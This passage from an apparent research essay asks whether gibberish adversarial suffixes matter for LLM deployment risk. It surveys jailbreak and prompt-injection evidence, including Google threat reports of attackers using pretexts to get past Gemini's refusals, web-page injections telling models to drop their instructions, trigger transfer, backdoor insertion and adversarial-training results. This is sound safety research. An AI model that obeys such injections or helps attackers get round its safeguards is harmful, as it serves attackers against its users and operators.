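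Bullwinkel and colleagues borrow the remark that "real attackers don't compute gradients, they prompt engineer" from an earlier paper by Apruzzese and colleagues. That paper looked at 100 web pages that had got past a machine-learning detector of phishing sites, probably by design. Their makers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or stretching a logo. This is evidence about real criminals, which is rare in this field, but they were fooling a phishing detector, not a language model.

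Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that hand-written jailbreaks circulate on online forums much more widely than adversarial suffixes do. This is their most direct evidence on premise 3, but they give no counts and could not see what attackers share privately. Most of their other evidence comes from testers imitating attackers. It shows that simple attacks work well enough, which is a reason to expect attackers to use them, but it doesn't show what attackers send.

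The argument that gibberish triggers are hard to produce also applies only to some kinds of gibberish. Larger models can often read text in encodings such as base64, which turns a sentence into a string of letters and digits, and may follow malicious instructions written that way. The encoded text looks like nonsense to a person, but an attacker can produce it instantly with free software and without access to the model.

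### Attackers who use Gemini

Google can watch some attackers directly because they use its Gemini models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) describes the jailbreak attempts as "basic and based on publicly available prompts". Computer Weekly reports only a "handful" of attempts, including one in which a government-backed group copied public prompts into Gemini. According to Fortune (2025), one group tried several public jailbreaks to get code for a tool that knocks websites offline by flooding them with traffic, and Google said its safeguards restricted the replies. TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* adds that the government-backed groups came from more than 20 countries and that attackers failed to find new techniques.

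Later reports describe attackers who had become better at lying. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) reports that a group linked to China asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the group had already broken into. When Gemini declined, the group claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, a type of hacking competition, and got useful help. It began many of its later prompts with the same story. An Iranian group posed as a student working on a final university project.

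The February 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a Chinese group that claimed to be a security researcher trying out a new tool. The May 2026 edition describes another group that told Gemini it was a network security expert examining routers. Google calls this "a simple form of prompt injection". These prompts are fluent, so a perplexity filter would be unlikely to stop them. Honest students and security researchers send very similar ones.

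The February report also says that during 2025 Google saw no direct attacks on frontier models by the government-backed groups and propaganda operations it tracks. Google saw companies and researchers trying to copy Gemini's abilities by collecting its answers, in one campaign with more than 100,000 prompts. Some people who misuse models therefore already automate their prompting on a large scale, even if the prompts are readable.

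These reports are the best evidence available on what serious attackers do, but they have large gaps. They cover cases chosen for their interest to security professionals and don't count jailbreaks by type. Google can't see what people do with openly available models on their own computers, where suffix searches are easiest to run, and it can't report successful attacks on Gemini that it failed to notice. The reports also focus on spies, criminals and propagandists, and contain little about the probably much larger number of people who paste something from a forum to get an answer that a chatbot would otherwise refuse.

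### Prompt injections on web pages

Prompt injections leave more public evidence than jailbreaks because attackers can plant them on public web pages. In a study published in April 2026, Google searched several monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, a public web archive, each containing two to three billion pages. Google used software to find pages with phrases typical of prompt injections, then used Gemini to separate real attempts from articles about the subject, and had people check the results.

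Many of the injections were pranks, attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business, or instructions meant to keep AI agents away. A few tried to steal data or delete the files on a user's computer. They were mostly crude, and Google did not find significant numbers of the advanced attacks that security researchers had published in 2025. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

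Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, counted more systematically. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 phrases, added results from two search engines that scan internet-connected machines, and reviewed the matches by hand. They confirmed 15,387 injections. Those in Common Crawl were on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000.

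The injections were very repetitive. Khodayari and colleagues grouped them into 363 templates by wording, and 54 of these accounted for 95% of all cases. The most common template, with 3,504 copies, is plain English text telling a model to drop its instructions and return random numbers, so only the reply is nonsense. Website operators had placed about four fifths of the injections found in Common Crawl. Many wanted to protect their content or detect bots, and only 13 injections in the whole collection were attempts to extract secrets. A shop owner who disrupts a competitor's scraper is still trying to make a model fail, so these injections belong in the attacker distribution, although the harm may be slight.

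They also tested whether the injections work by giving 13 models the pages containing 100 of them, each in four formats, and asking for a summary. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). Small models that received the page as plain text did so in 8% of runs, while closed commercial models did so in 0.6% of runs across all formats. These figures come from a single summarising task, and an agent that uses tools could follow injections more or less often.

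Both scans are seriously limited as evidence for premise 3 because they searched for readable phrases. They would have missed any page whose only injection was a gibberish string, however common such pages were. Khodayari and colleagues considered searching by perplexity but found it too expensive for more than a billion pages. They call their count a lower bound and say it may miss injections that are disguised, in other languages or of a new type. Neither scan covered most social media. A website could also show its injection only to AI agents and give the archive a clean page.

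The scans could have caught gibberish attached to a readable instruction, as the 2023 suffixes are attached to readable requests. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections into eight techniques, such as role play and appeals to authority, and none of them involves gibberish. But they took these categories from earlier research, so a few strange suffixes might not have shown up in the totals. The scans show that plain, crude injections are common enough to find, but not how rare gibberish is.

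### Simple and complex injections

Attackers might also avoid gibberish because it doesn't work better. In *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 ways of telling a model to abandon its task for another one. Five were simple, such as announcing that the task is complete and giving a new one. The other sixteen were complex, with fifteen taken from collections of jailbreaks and injections and one optimised suffix. The researchers combined each of the 21 with 185 injected tasks and 37 applications, for 143,745 queries per complete set. Thirty of the applications used the instructions of real chatbots built on OpenAI's platform.

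| Model | Success of simple instructions | Success of complex instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 39.7% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 32.1% | 21.7% |

Cui and colleagues suggest that simple instructions resemble what users normally type, whereas developers have trained models to resist well-known jailbreaks. This helps explain why attackers keep to plain language. But almost all the complex instructions in the table are readable, so the table doesn't compare plain language with gibberish.

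The optimised suffix ranked 10th of the 21 on Llama 3 and 11th on Mixtral, another open model. On Llama 3, the five simple instructions were all in the top six, and the suffix did better than 11 of the 15 other complex instructions. Cui and colleagues optimised the suffix without the application's own instructions, because an attacker who plants text in a web page doesn't know them. They also optimised it only on Llama 3 and reused it on the other models, which was a further disadvantage there. A suffix fitted to the complete input might do better.

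They excluded applications with tools and didn't attack any live product, so a real product's filters could change the ranking. Still, an attacker who can succeed more often by typing a sentence has little reason to spend hours searching for a suffix. This and the reports from Microsoft and Google make it likely that gibberish is a small share of what attackers now send. Nobody has shown that the share is small enough to ignore, and it could change quickly.

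### Searching and copying

A user distribution changes slowly because it reflects what millions of people want from day to day. Attackers instead look for something that works, and once one of them finds it, others can copy it. The government-backed group pasted public jailbreaks into Gemini, and the website operators used the same few templates thousands of times. The group that claimed to be in a hacking competition reused an approach that had already worked for it.

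We therefore can't use the number of possible strings to estimate how likely attackers are to send a particular one. Pasting a twenty-token suffix takes no more effort than pasting a sentence. If somebody publishes a suffix that works on a popular chatbot, the share of requests containing it can rise overnight from nearly zero to one in 10,000.

Software can do the copying too. The May 2026 report from Google Threat Intelligence Group describes PROMPTSPY, Android malware that sends a fixed prompt to Gemini to work out where to tap on the screen. The prompt gives the model a harmless role to play to get past its safety filters, and each infected phone can send the same text. The group's February report describes Xanthorox, an underground service that is advertised as running its own model but relies on jailbroken commercial ones. If the operator of such a service had a suffix that worked,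 they could add it to every customer's request without any customer seeing it.

These examples used readable prompts, as far as Google's descriptions show. But gibberish would spread just as easily through the same channels, and looking odd wouldn't stop a program from sending it.

### Text that no person reads

Natural-looking text helps an attacker only if somebody or something checks for it. A customer who notices a line of nonsense in an email might get suspicious, but visitors won't see most of the injections on web pages. In the collection of Khodayari and colleagues, about 87% were invisible. About 70% of the total were in parts of the page that browsers don't display, such as comments in the code or the headers that a server sends ahead of the page. Many others were hidden in the page itself, for example in text the same colour as the background.

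An attacker who hides text in this way could replace it with gibberish, and human visitors would be no more likely to notice. Whether this is worth doing depends on how well the readable text works. Closed commercial models obeyed the study's injections in only 0.6% of runs, so an attacker who cares about the result has a reason to look for something better. Many people who plant injections may not care much, since they are running experiments or playing pranks.

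Google expects the attacks to become more sophisticated as AI agents become more valuable targets and attackers use their own agents to cut costs. That would weaken Microsoft's argument that optimised attacks are too expensive to be worthwhile. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultancy Mandiant, also describes attacks moving from direct chat prompts to complex indirect prompt injection.

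Some criminals already write text for machines without caring how it looks to people. According to CTech's *Cybercriminals are turning AI's safety guardrails against it*, a criminal group pasted schematics for biological and nuclear weapons into the comments of its malicious code. Computers ignore comments when running a program, but an AI security scanner reads them, and the group wanted the scanner to refuse to inspect the file. The text was readable, but a human reviewer would have found it absurd there.

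A filter can still catch hidden gibberish, but only if the developer applies it to everything the model reads, including web pages and files. Otherwise an attacker can easily put a gibberish trigger in the hidden part of a page.

### Whether a trigger works on another model

Attackers can't compute gradients on a commercial model whose weights are secret, but they can search for triggers on an open model and hope that these transfer, meaning that they also work on the commercial one. Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that their suffixes often transferred to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but rarely to Claude. If triggers generally transfer well, a little computation on one open model could threaten every chatbot.

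In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) tested this on 13 open models. They used the search method and combinations of open models that had produced the transferable suffixes in 2023. They optimised three triggers for each combination, then measured how much adding a trigger increased the share of harmful requests that a model answered. This measure excludes requests the model would have answered without the trigger.

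The results depended mainly on how developers had trained the models for safety. Some had been trained only on examples of good replies, and the triggers worked on several of these, though not consistently. Six others had also been trained on preferences (judgements about which of two replies is better), as most commercial chatbots are. The average increase on all six was close to zero.

Even triggers optimised on a preference-trained model often failed. On the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, they raised the success rate by an average of 4 percentage points, or one extra request in the set of 25. Triggers also failed to transfer between the 7-billion and 13-billion versions.

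The two studies don't contradict each other. Meade and colleagues repeated part of the 2023 experiment and got similar results on the models both studies used. They attribute their different conclusion to the wider range of models they tested. They gave little weight to their results on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because OpenAI might have blocked such triggers in the meantime and nobody outside the company knows what filters it applies to the models.

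A trigger found on an open model probably won't work on a well-trained commercial one. A business that runs a lightly trained open model has more reason to worry. Most triggers optimised on such models also worked on new harmful requests from five other test sets, so one string could serve many attackers with different aims.

Poor transfer is only limited reassurance, because an attacker can try many triggers and needs only one to work. If each had a 1% chance of transferring, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 200 would transfer is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The true figure is probably lower, since a model that resists one suffix is likely to resist similar ones. Still, testing three triggers at a time can't rule out rare successes.

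The other reason is that a trigger can spread between people without transferring between models. If somebody finds a suffix that works on a popular chatbot, others can copy it and use it on the same chatbot. The developer shouldn't be reassured if the suffix fails on other companies' models.

Meade and colleagues also tested fluent jailbreaks produced by automated search and found that these, like gibberish triggers, transferred inconsistently between models. A developer who gives gibberish suffixes less weight because they transfer poorly should treat machine-made fluent prompts similarly.

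### Planted backdoors

Attackers have the strongest reason to prefer gibberish when they plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that is trained into a model and appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. If the trigger were an ordinary word, a tester or an honest user might set it off by accident and report the misbehaviour. The attacker therefore has reason to choose a string that users are very unlikely to type, although under premise 3 that low probability is a reason to ignore the string.

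Meade and colleagues cite several studies in which a small amount of additional training was enough to insert a backdoor. An attacker would need to influence that training, for example by contributing data or publishing a modified copy of an open model. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that a criminal group had compromised AI software packages to get into companies' networks, and Mandiant warns that one poisoned data source or model dependency can make a trusted agent act against its owner. But tampering with the software around a model is easier than training a trigger into it, and isn't evidence that anyone has trained in a trigger.

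The harm term matters more than usual for backdoors, because the attacker chooses when to use one. Suppose an automated payment system handles ten billion inputs. Ordinary failures occur once in 100,000 inputs and cost $10 each, totaling $1 million. An attacker uses a backdoor once and steals $5 million. The trigger appears in one of the ten billion inputs but causes five sixths of the damage.

An estimate made in advance also has to include the probability that the backdoor exists. If that is 1%, the expected loss is $50,000, or a twentieth of the loss from ordinary failures. These numbers are invented. The probability would be much lower for a model that a careful company trained itself than for a modified copy from an unknown source. If a red team finds a short nonsense string that reliably makes such a copy perform one specific harmful action, the developer has to allow for the possibility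 that someone else knows it.

### Ten million requests a day

Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests a day and honest use causes a failure once in 100,000 requests, the rate estimated earlier for the thousand red-team draws. Honest use then causes 100 failures a day. At first, a gibberish trigger appears in one request in a billion and works half the time, so it causes one failure every 200 days.

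Then somebody publishes the trigger, and people copy it until it appears in one request in 10,000. Of those 1,000 requests a day, 500 cause failures, so the total rises from 100 failures a day to 600. If the developer installs a filter that stops 99% of the requests with the trigger, they cause only 5 failures a day.

| Situation | Requests with the trigger per day | Failures from the trigger | Failures from honest use | Trigger's share of failures |
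|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 0.01 | 0.005 | 100 | 0.005% |
| After publication, no filter | 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 83% |
| After publication, with filter | 1,000 | 5 | 100 | 5% |

The model and the elicitation probability are the same in all three rows. Before the trigger was published, a red team could have correctly reported that it caused almost no failures, but a developer would have been wrong to conclude that it would never cause many. Without a filter, the trigger causes as many failures as honest use does if it appears in only one request in 50,000.

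An estimate for the coming year should therefore include the chance of publication. Suppose there is a 20% chance that such a trigger will spread, and that the developer would take ten days to block it. The expected number of failures from gibberish is then 0.2 × 10 days × 500 failures per day, or 1,000, which adds about 3% to the 36,500 expected from honest use. With the filter already in place, gibberish would add only 10.

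The filter catches 99% of attempts that use the trigger as people first copied it. Once attackers know about the filter, they may adapt the trigger to pass it, as Boreiko and colleagues did with gibberish attacks. If an adapted trigger got past the filter 80% of the time, it would cause 400 failures a day instead of 5.

Some of the 500 failures would also have happened without the trigger. An attacker who can already get a forbidden answer with a readable jailbreak gains nothing from the trigger except perhaps convenience. If 400 of the 500 requests would have succeeded with a readable jailbreak, publishing the trigger adds only 100 failures. The trigger does more damage where readable attacks fail, and automated search has defeated safeguards that human testers had not. A red team can estimate how many failures the trigger adds by retrying the 500 requests with the best readable jailbreaks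 it knows and counting those that no longer succeed.

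## Whether failures on gibberish predict failures on ordinary prompts

Premise 4 is that failures on gibberish are no evidence about failures on likely inputs. They could be evidence of three things. They might predict the *rate* of ordinary failures, so that the models that fail most on gibberish also fail most in normal use. They might predict the *kind*, such as whether a model is more likely to help with malware or with harassment. Or they might show only that ordinary failures *exist*, meaning that at least one plain-language prompt would also make the model fail. Estimating deployment risk mostly requires knowing the rate.

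The ideal experiment would measure how often gibberish makes each of many models fail, then how often the same models fail during a year of real use. Nobody seems to have done this. Instead, researchers take a list of harmful requests and compare how often a model complies when they state each request plainly, wrap it in a readable jailbreak, or add a gibberish suffix. The plain requests are the closest of these to ordinary prompts, though honest users rarely make harmful requests.

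### Ranking models by different attacks

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tested 33 models with 18 attacks. The table gives failure rates over 400 requests for five of the openly available models, which are now old. In the PAIR attack, a second language model keeps rewriting the request in readable language until the tested model complies.

| Model | Suffix search | PAIR | Hand-written jailbreaks | Plain request |
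|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32.5% | 9.3% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Vicuna 13B | 67.0% | 47.5% | 40.0% | 19.8% |
| Orca 2 13B | 50.7% | 55.8% | 42.4% | 44.5% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 57.5% | 56.8% | 61.2% | 61.3% |
| Zephyr 7B | 69.5% | 58.8% | 66.0% | 65.8% |

SOLAR complied with three times as many plain requests as Vicuna, but it would look safer than Vicuna in a test that used only requests with suffixes. SOLAR complied slightly less often with suffixes than without them. Llama 2 failed on a third of the requests with suffixes and on almost none without them.

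The full results have a figure in every column for 18 open models, excluding one that Mazeika and colleagues had trained to resist suffixes. Across these 18, the rank correlation between failures on suffixes and failures on plain requests is about 0.55, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order and 0 that the orders are unrelated. For hand-written jailbreaks it is about 0.65 and for PAIR about 0.4. Three of the models belong to the Llama 2 family, which did best in every column, and they account for much of the agreement. Without them, the correlations fall to about 0.2 for plain requests, 0.4 for hand-written jailbreaks and zero for PAIR. So failures on suffixes could identify a family with unusually thorough safety training, but they were little use for ranking the other models.

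In the invented example that introduced premise 4, a gibberish trigger was informative because red teams found one much more often in models with shallow safety training than in those with thorough training. But the suffix search broke all 18 of these models on at least 30% of requests. If a red team with full access can find suffixes that work on practically any model, finding some is almost no evidence of whether a model's safety training was shallow or thorough, so premise 4 is right when all we know is that the red team found some. The share of requests that suffixes break is somewhat more informative. The three models on which suffixes broke less than 40% of requests complied with fewer than 3% of plain requests, while the other fifteen complied with between 13% and 66%.

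A later study, *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (2025), found a much closer relationship. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues combined six attack methods into a simulated red team, which made 727 attempts at each of 300 harmful requests. They ran it on 33 small open models and counted a request as broken if any attempt succeeded. They then sent each request once in plain words. The models' rankings on the two tests had a correlation of 0.94 across model families. By a related measure, in about nine out of ten random pairs of models, the one that complied with more plain requests was also the one the red team broke more often.

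At least 450 of the 727 attempts used gibberish suffixes, but the rest included hand-written jailbreaks and PAIR, so the result doesn't show the effect of gibberish alone. A mixture of attacks probably reflects a model's overall weakness better than any single attack. The models' rankings under attack and on plain requests also agreed much better than their failure rates did. Most models complied with fewer than 5% of plain requests unless the red team's success rate against them was close to 100%, so an attack success rate of 60%, for example, didn't correspond to any particular rate of ordinary failure.

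The attacks took about 29 minutes of computation per request on a fast chip, and the plain request took a second, so a developer who wants to know how a model handles plain requests can just send them. Attacks would be more useful for predicting failures too rare to measure that way. Beyer and colleagues point out that with few test prompts, a robust model's measured failure rate on plain requests will often be exactly zero. Two such models may still differ under attack, and the difference might predict which one will fail more often over a billion requests. But the study compared models whose plain failures were common enough to count, so its results don't show whether the ranking holds when those failures happen once in a million tries.

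### Readable attacks

Other recent comparisons leave gibberish out. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from jailbreaks generated against four small open models. They kept the 500 that worked on the most models and sent them unchanged to other models, including larger and commercial ones. These prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average, compared with 53.1% for 500 drawn at random from the same pool. Zhang and colleagues used only attack methods that produce meaningful text, so that people could learn something from the prompts.

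A readable failure on a few models can therefore predict readable failures on others well. Meade and colleagues found that gibberish triggers transfer much less reliably. This suggests that readable jailbreaks exploit something many models have in common, while gibberish suffixes depend more on the details of one model. It doesn't settle whether a gibberish trigger predicts failures on ordinary prompts to the *same* model.

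The failure rate on readable prompts also depends on the attacker, so there is no single rate for gibberish failures to predict. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models attack other language models with readable prompts, in more than 600 pairings. Attacks usually worked well when the attacker scored at least as high as its target on a general knowledge test, and much less well when the target scored higher. Four early Llama models were unusually hard to break for their ability. A model might therefore fail more often on readable prompts when the attacker is more capable, even though its responses to gibberish haven't changed.

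### Whether repairing one kind of failure repairs the other

If gibberish failures and ordinary failures have a common cause, then removing one kind should reduce the other. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to resist suffixes. They kept a pool of 180 harmful requests with suffixes attached, and in each round they used the suffix search to improve a few of them against the current version of the model. They then adjusted the model to lower

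−ln(1 − p(harmful opening | x)) − ln p(refusal | x),

where x is a request with its suffix. The first term grows when the model is likely to begin a harmful answer, and the second grows when it is unlikely to refuse. They also trained the model on normal conversations, to keep it useful.

The natural comparison is with Zephyr 7B, which its developers trained on similar conversations but not against suffixes. Zephyr failed on 69.5% of suffix attacks, and the new model failed on 5.5%. The new model also failed less often on plain requests (14.2%, compared with 65.8% for Zephyr) and on hand-written jailbreaks (13.6%, compared with 66.0%). But PAIR still worked on it 48.0% of the time, compared with 58.8% on Zephyr, and a related attack that explores several rewrites at once worked 60.8% of the time, compared with 66.5%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that training may need to include several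 different attacks.

The improvement on plain requests has a simpler explanation than a common cause. Every training example contained a harmful request in plain words, followed by the suffix, so a model could lower its score by learning to refuse the request, whatever the suffix. Zephyr had much room to improve because it refused so few plain requests. A model that already refuses nearly all of them would have less to gain.

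*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared automated attacks with attacks by experienced human testers. The testers held conversations with the models and had up to 30 minutes for each of 240 requests. A second tester, and sometimes a third, could try if the first had only partial success or a reviewer rejected the result. The researchers applied three published defences to the same Llama 3 model. Circuit breakers disrupt the internal activity that leads to harmful replies. Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's internal activity during training so that the model learns to refuse anyway. DeRTa teaches the model to refuse even partway through a harmful answer.

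| Defence | Suffix search | PAIR | Any of six automated attacks | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 2.9% | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.9% | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa | 35.0% | 29.6% | 68.3% | 87.9% |

A fourth defence, the commercial system Cygnet, had an attack success rate of zero in its developers' automated tests, but the human testers broke it on 70.4% of requests. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly because the set-ups may have differed.

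PAIR writes readable prompts and did hardly better than the suffix search, so the human testers' advantage probably came from something other than readability, such as being able to continue the conversation, which they did in 92% of their successful attacks. This weakens the study as evidence that defences against gibberish don't stop humans, which is how people often cite it. The defence that did worst against suffixes also did worst against people, though three defences are too few to establish a pattern. Two defences with identical scores on suffixes differed by 24 percentage points against people, so a low failure rate against automated attacks can't be read as a low failure rate in general.

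### Training on fluent prompts

The best recent evidence on repairs comes from *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026). To find fluent prompts that would naturally lead to a harmful reply, they fixed a harmful reply y and had a diffusion language model fill in the prompt x before it, which amounts to sampling from p(x | y). They used a diffusion model because it can fill in missing text anywhere, while most language models can only continue a text from left to right.

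They call prompts like these "data-specific" because the prompts follow patterns in the language that most models learn from. They call suffixes "model-specific" because a suffix is likely to elicit harmful output from one model but not from models in general. Premise 4 depends on a similar distinction, since only data-specific failures are obviously connected to what people write.

The next table shows how often attacks on 100 harmful requests succeeded against Llama 3 8B after different kinds of training. Random garbling tries many versions of each request with randomly altered text. Continuous adversarial training alters the numbers that represent the tokens instead of the tokens themselves. Mixed training combines these alterations with rewritten prompts.

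| Training | Suffix search | PAIR | Random garbling | Plain requests | Sampled fluent prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% |
| Mixed training | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% |
| Sampled fluent prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% |
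| Fluent prompts plus continuous training | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% |

The first four defences reduced failures on suffixes to less than 10%, and most of them also eliminated nearly all failures on plain requests. But the sampled fluent prompts still broke the models on 77% to 94% of requests. *MixAT* (2025), which introduced the mixed training, reported that this training improved robustness even to attacks outside its training set. That is true for several columns here, but not for the last column.

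Training on fluent prompts alone roughly halved failures on suffixes but did little to reduce failures on random garbling. Transfer was partial in both directions. Hu and colleagues got the best overall result from combining the two approaches, but even then, at least one attack succeeded on 36% of requests.

The researchers also tested whether any fluent training data would work. For each request, they sampled 1,000 prompts, then trained one model on the 16 most effective attacks and another on the 16 least effective. When both models were tuned to answer harmless requests equally often, the model trained on the most effective attacks resisted 78% of the fluent attacks, and the other resisted only 39%. Developers apparently have to find fluent prompts that actually cause failures, and can't use a collection of gibberish suffixes instead.

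The sampled prompts are fluent, but Hu and colleagues searched for ones that produce harm, so a 90% success rate doesn't mean that honest users would see a similar rate. They also trained and tested on prompts from the same sampling method, which favours their own defence. Some of the improvement with the defences came from models refusing more of everything. With most of the defences, the model answered about 46% of harmless but alarming-sounding questions, down from 66%. A model that refuses nearly everything will rarely fail on gibberish or on plain requests, but the low failure rate on one doesn't cause the low rate on the other.

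Robustness can fail to transfer even between two kinds of gibberish. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), training against the suffix search protected models of every size from a weaker attack of the same type, but it did not effectively protect any of them when the hostile string came before the request instead of after it. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested models that grade texts instead of writing them. Their robustness often transferred poorly between attacks that insert new content and attacks that alter existing words, although it transferred fairly well for models that score chatbot replies.

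A low failure rate on gibberish therefore probably reflects thorough safety training in general, unless the developer trained the model against gibberish suffixes. In that case, the low rate may reflect only that training and is weak evidence about anything else.

### The kinds of request that fail

Even if failures on gibberish don't predict how often a model fails on ordinary prompts, they could still show which subjects it handles badly. An adversarial suffix is usually attached to a readable request, so the request determines the subject of the harm. If 350 suffix failures all concern weapons, the red team may have asked only about weapons. The failures help identify weak areas only if the team tried many subjects and the model failed more easily on some than on others.

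HarmBench allows one such comparison. Some of its requests stand alone, while others come with material to work on, such as a profile of a person to deceive. Against the model trained to resist suffixes, the suffix search succeeded on 0% of the standalone requests and 21% of those with accompanying material. Plain wording succeeded on 1% and 48%. The suffixes pointed to the right weak area but understated its failure rate by more than half.

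The requests with accompanying material were also easier to break on most other models, with most attacks, so the red team might have predicted the same weakness without running any suffixes. The pattern also doesn't hold everywhere. Li and colleagues found that automated attacks were less successful than human testers on harassment and bullying. A developer who relied on the automated results would have been too confident that the model would refuse harassment requests, which ordinary users probably make more often than requests about chemical weapons.

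Human testers and automated searches also use different tactics. Panfilov and colleagues note that human testers often miss unnatural inputs that automated searches find, while automated methods don't naturally find some human tricks, such as putting the request in the past tense or spreading it over several messages. An ordinary user could easily do either by accident, and a developer won't learn about these tricks from a list of suffixes.

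### What a suffix does inside a model

Experiments on failure rates can't show whether gibberish and ordinary prompts make a model fail for the same reason, so some researchers study the model's internal workings. Angell and colleagues made their unsafe models by weakening an internal direction linked to refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues had identified such a direction in each of 13 open chat models. Removing it made the models largely stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. They also found that an adversarial suffix weakened the signal along this direction.

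Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied how jailbreak suffixes work. They generated 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2, a small model from Google, optimising each one for a single harmful request. They then combined each suffix with each of 741 requests, making nearly 900,000 prompts. For some tests, they also generated 100 suffixes each for small Qwen and Llama models. Most of the Gemma suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%.

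Chat software adds a few formatting tokens after the user's message to mark where the reply begins. A model passes information from earlier tokens to later ones through attention, and Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked this flow from the suffix to various later parts of the text. In a sample of 1,000 successful jailbreaks, blocking the flow from the suffix to the formatting tokens made nearly all of them fail. They also took 300 failed attacks and copied in the attention output at the formatting tokens from a successful attack on the same request, which made most of them succeed.

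They then measured how much each part of the prompt contributes to what the model gathers at the last formatting token. If **a** is the total that attention adds there in a given layer, and **s** is the part of it that comes from the suffix, the suffix's score is

D = (**s** · **a**) / (**a** · **a**).

The scores of all parts of the prompt add up to 1. Suffixes from the search scored more than 1.5 times as high as other text in the same position, including random characters, harmless instructions and a hand-written jailbreak. In some layers the suffix had nearly all of the total score, and the harmful request had almost none. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to have higher scores, with a correlation of 0.55 in the layer where the link was strongest.

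The model seems to answer because the suffix crowds out the signs that the request is harmful. Few ordinary prompts would do this to the same extent, which is evidence that suffix failures are unusual. But the difference is one of degree, because readable text can also produce some of this effect. When Ben-Tov and colleagues started the suffix search from a hand-written jailbreak, the effect was already strong at the start of the search.

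Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried a repair that finds the strongest 1% of the connections from the user's message to the formatting tokens and reduces them to a tenth of their strength. The repair lowered the success rate of a set of suffix attacks from 60% to 9% for Gemma, 16% for Qwen and 24% for Llama. Scores on general tests fell by about two percentage points at most. A developer could therefore remove most suffix failures while hardly changing the model's ordinary answers. If ordinary failures depended on the same connections, the repair should reduce them too, but the researchers leave other kinds of attack to future work.

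### Text that people can't read but models can

A string may look like gibberish to people and still mean something to the model, as with base64-encoded text and the randomly garbled text in Hu and colleagues' experiments. The garbling succeeded on 99% of requests to the original Llama 3, and the model must have recovered the request from the garbled text to give a harmful answer that fit it.

Machine-composed strings can also carry meaning. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed and colleagues searched for nonsense strings that would make a model respond in nearly the same way as it did to readable prompts. They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the replies to the two prompts. Many of the nonsense strings also worked on other models. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025), Duan and colleagues rewrote training instructions as unreadable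 strings. Models trained on these strings did about as well on ordinary instructions as models trained on the readable originals.

These findings weaken premise 4 for some triggers. If a nonsense string affects the model in the same way as an ordinary sentence, a user could cause the same failure by writing that sentence. A red team could test this by looking for a readable prompt that produces nearly the same replies. If that prompt also causes the failure, the team should estimate how often people will send it and can ignore the string.

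Other strings have no such translation. Cherepanova and James Zou, in their 2024 paper *Talking Nonsense*, used a suffix search to find nonsense prompts that would make models produce chosen texts. Harmful texts were no harder to produce than harmless ones, which suggests that safety training hardly affected how the models treated such inputs. We can conclude from such a failure that safety training didn't cover some nonsense inputs, but not how well it works on the kinds of prompts people write.

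### How much a shared mechanism would show

Even if gibberish and ordinary prompts make a model fail in the same way, by weakening an internal signal until it drops below the threshold for refusal, the rate of ordinary failures would still be unknown. Suppose that differences in wording make the signal vary along a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit, and that a gibberish suffix lowers it by ten. The signal for a harmful request averages 2 units above the threshold in model A and 6 units above it in model B.

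The suffix easily defeats both models by the same mechanism, so the red team's finding is the same for each. But ordinary wording takes A below the threshold in 2.3% of requests and B in only about one in a billion, a difference of about 20 million times. To tell the models apart, the red team would need to know the *smallest* push that works.

With image classifiers, researchers can measure the push. An image is a list of numbers, so the distance between the original and the altered version is well defined. In 2019 Ford and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this to connect adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause a mistake, with mistakes on images that contain random noise. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is roughly flat near an image and lies at distance d, then adding random noise with standard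 deviation σ to every number causes an error with probability

μ = Φ(−d/σ),

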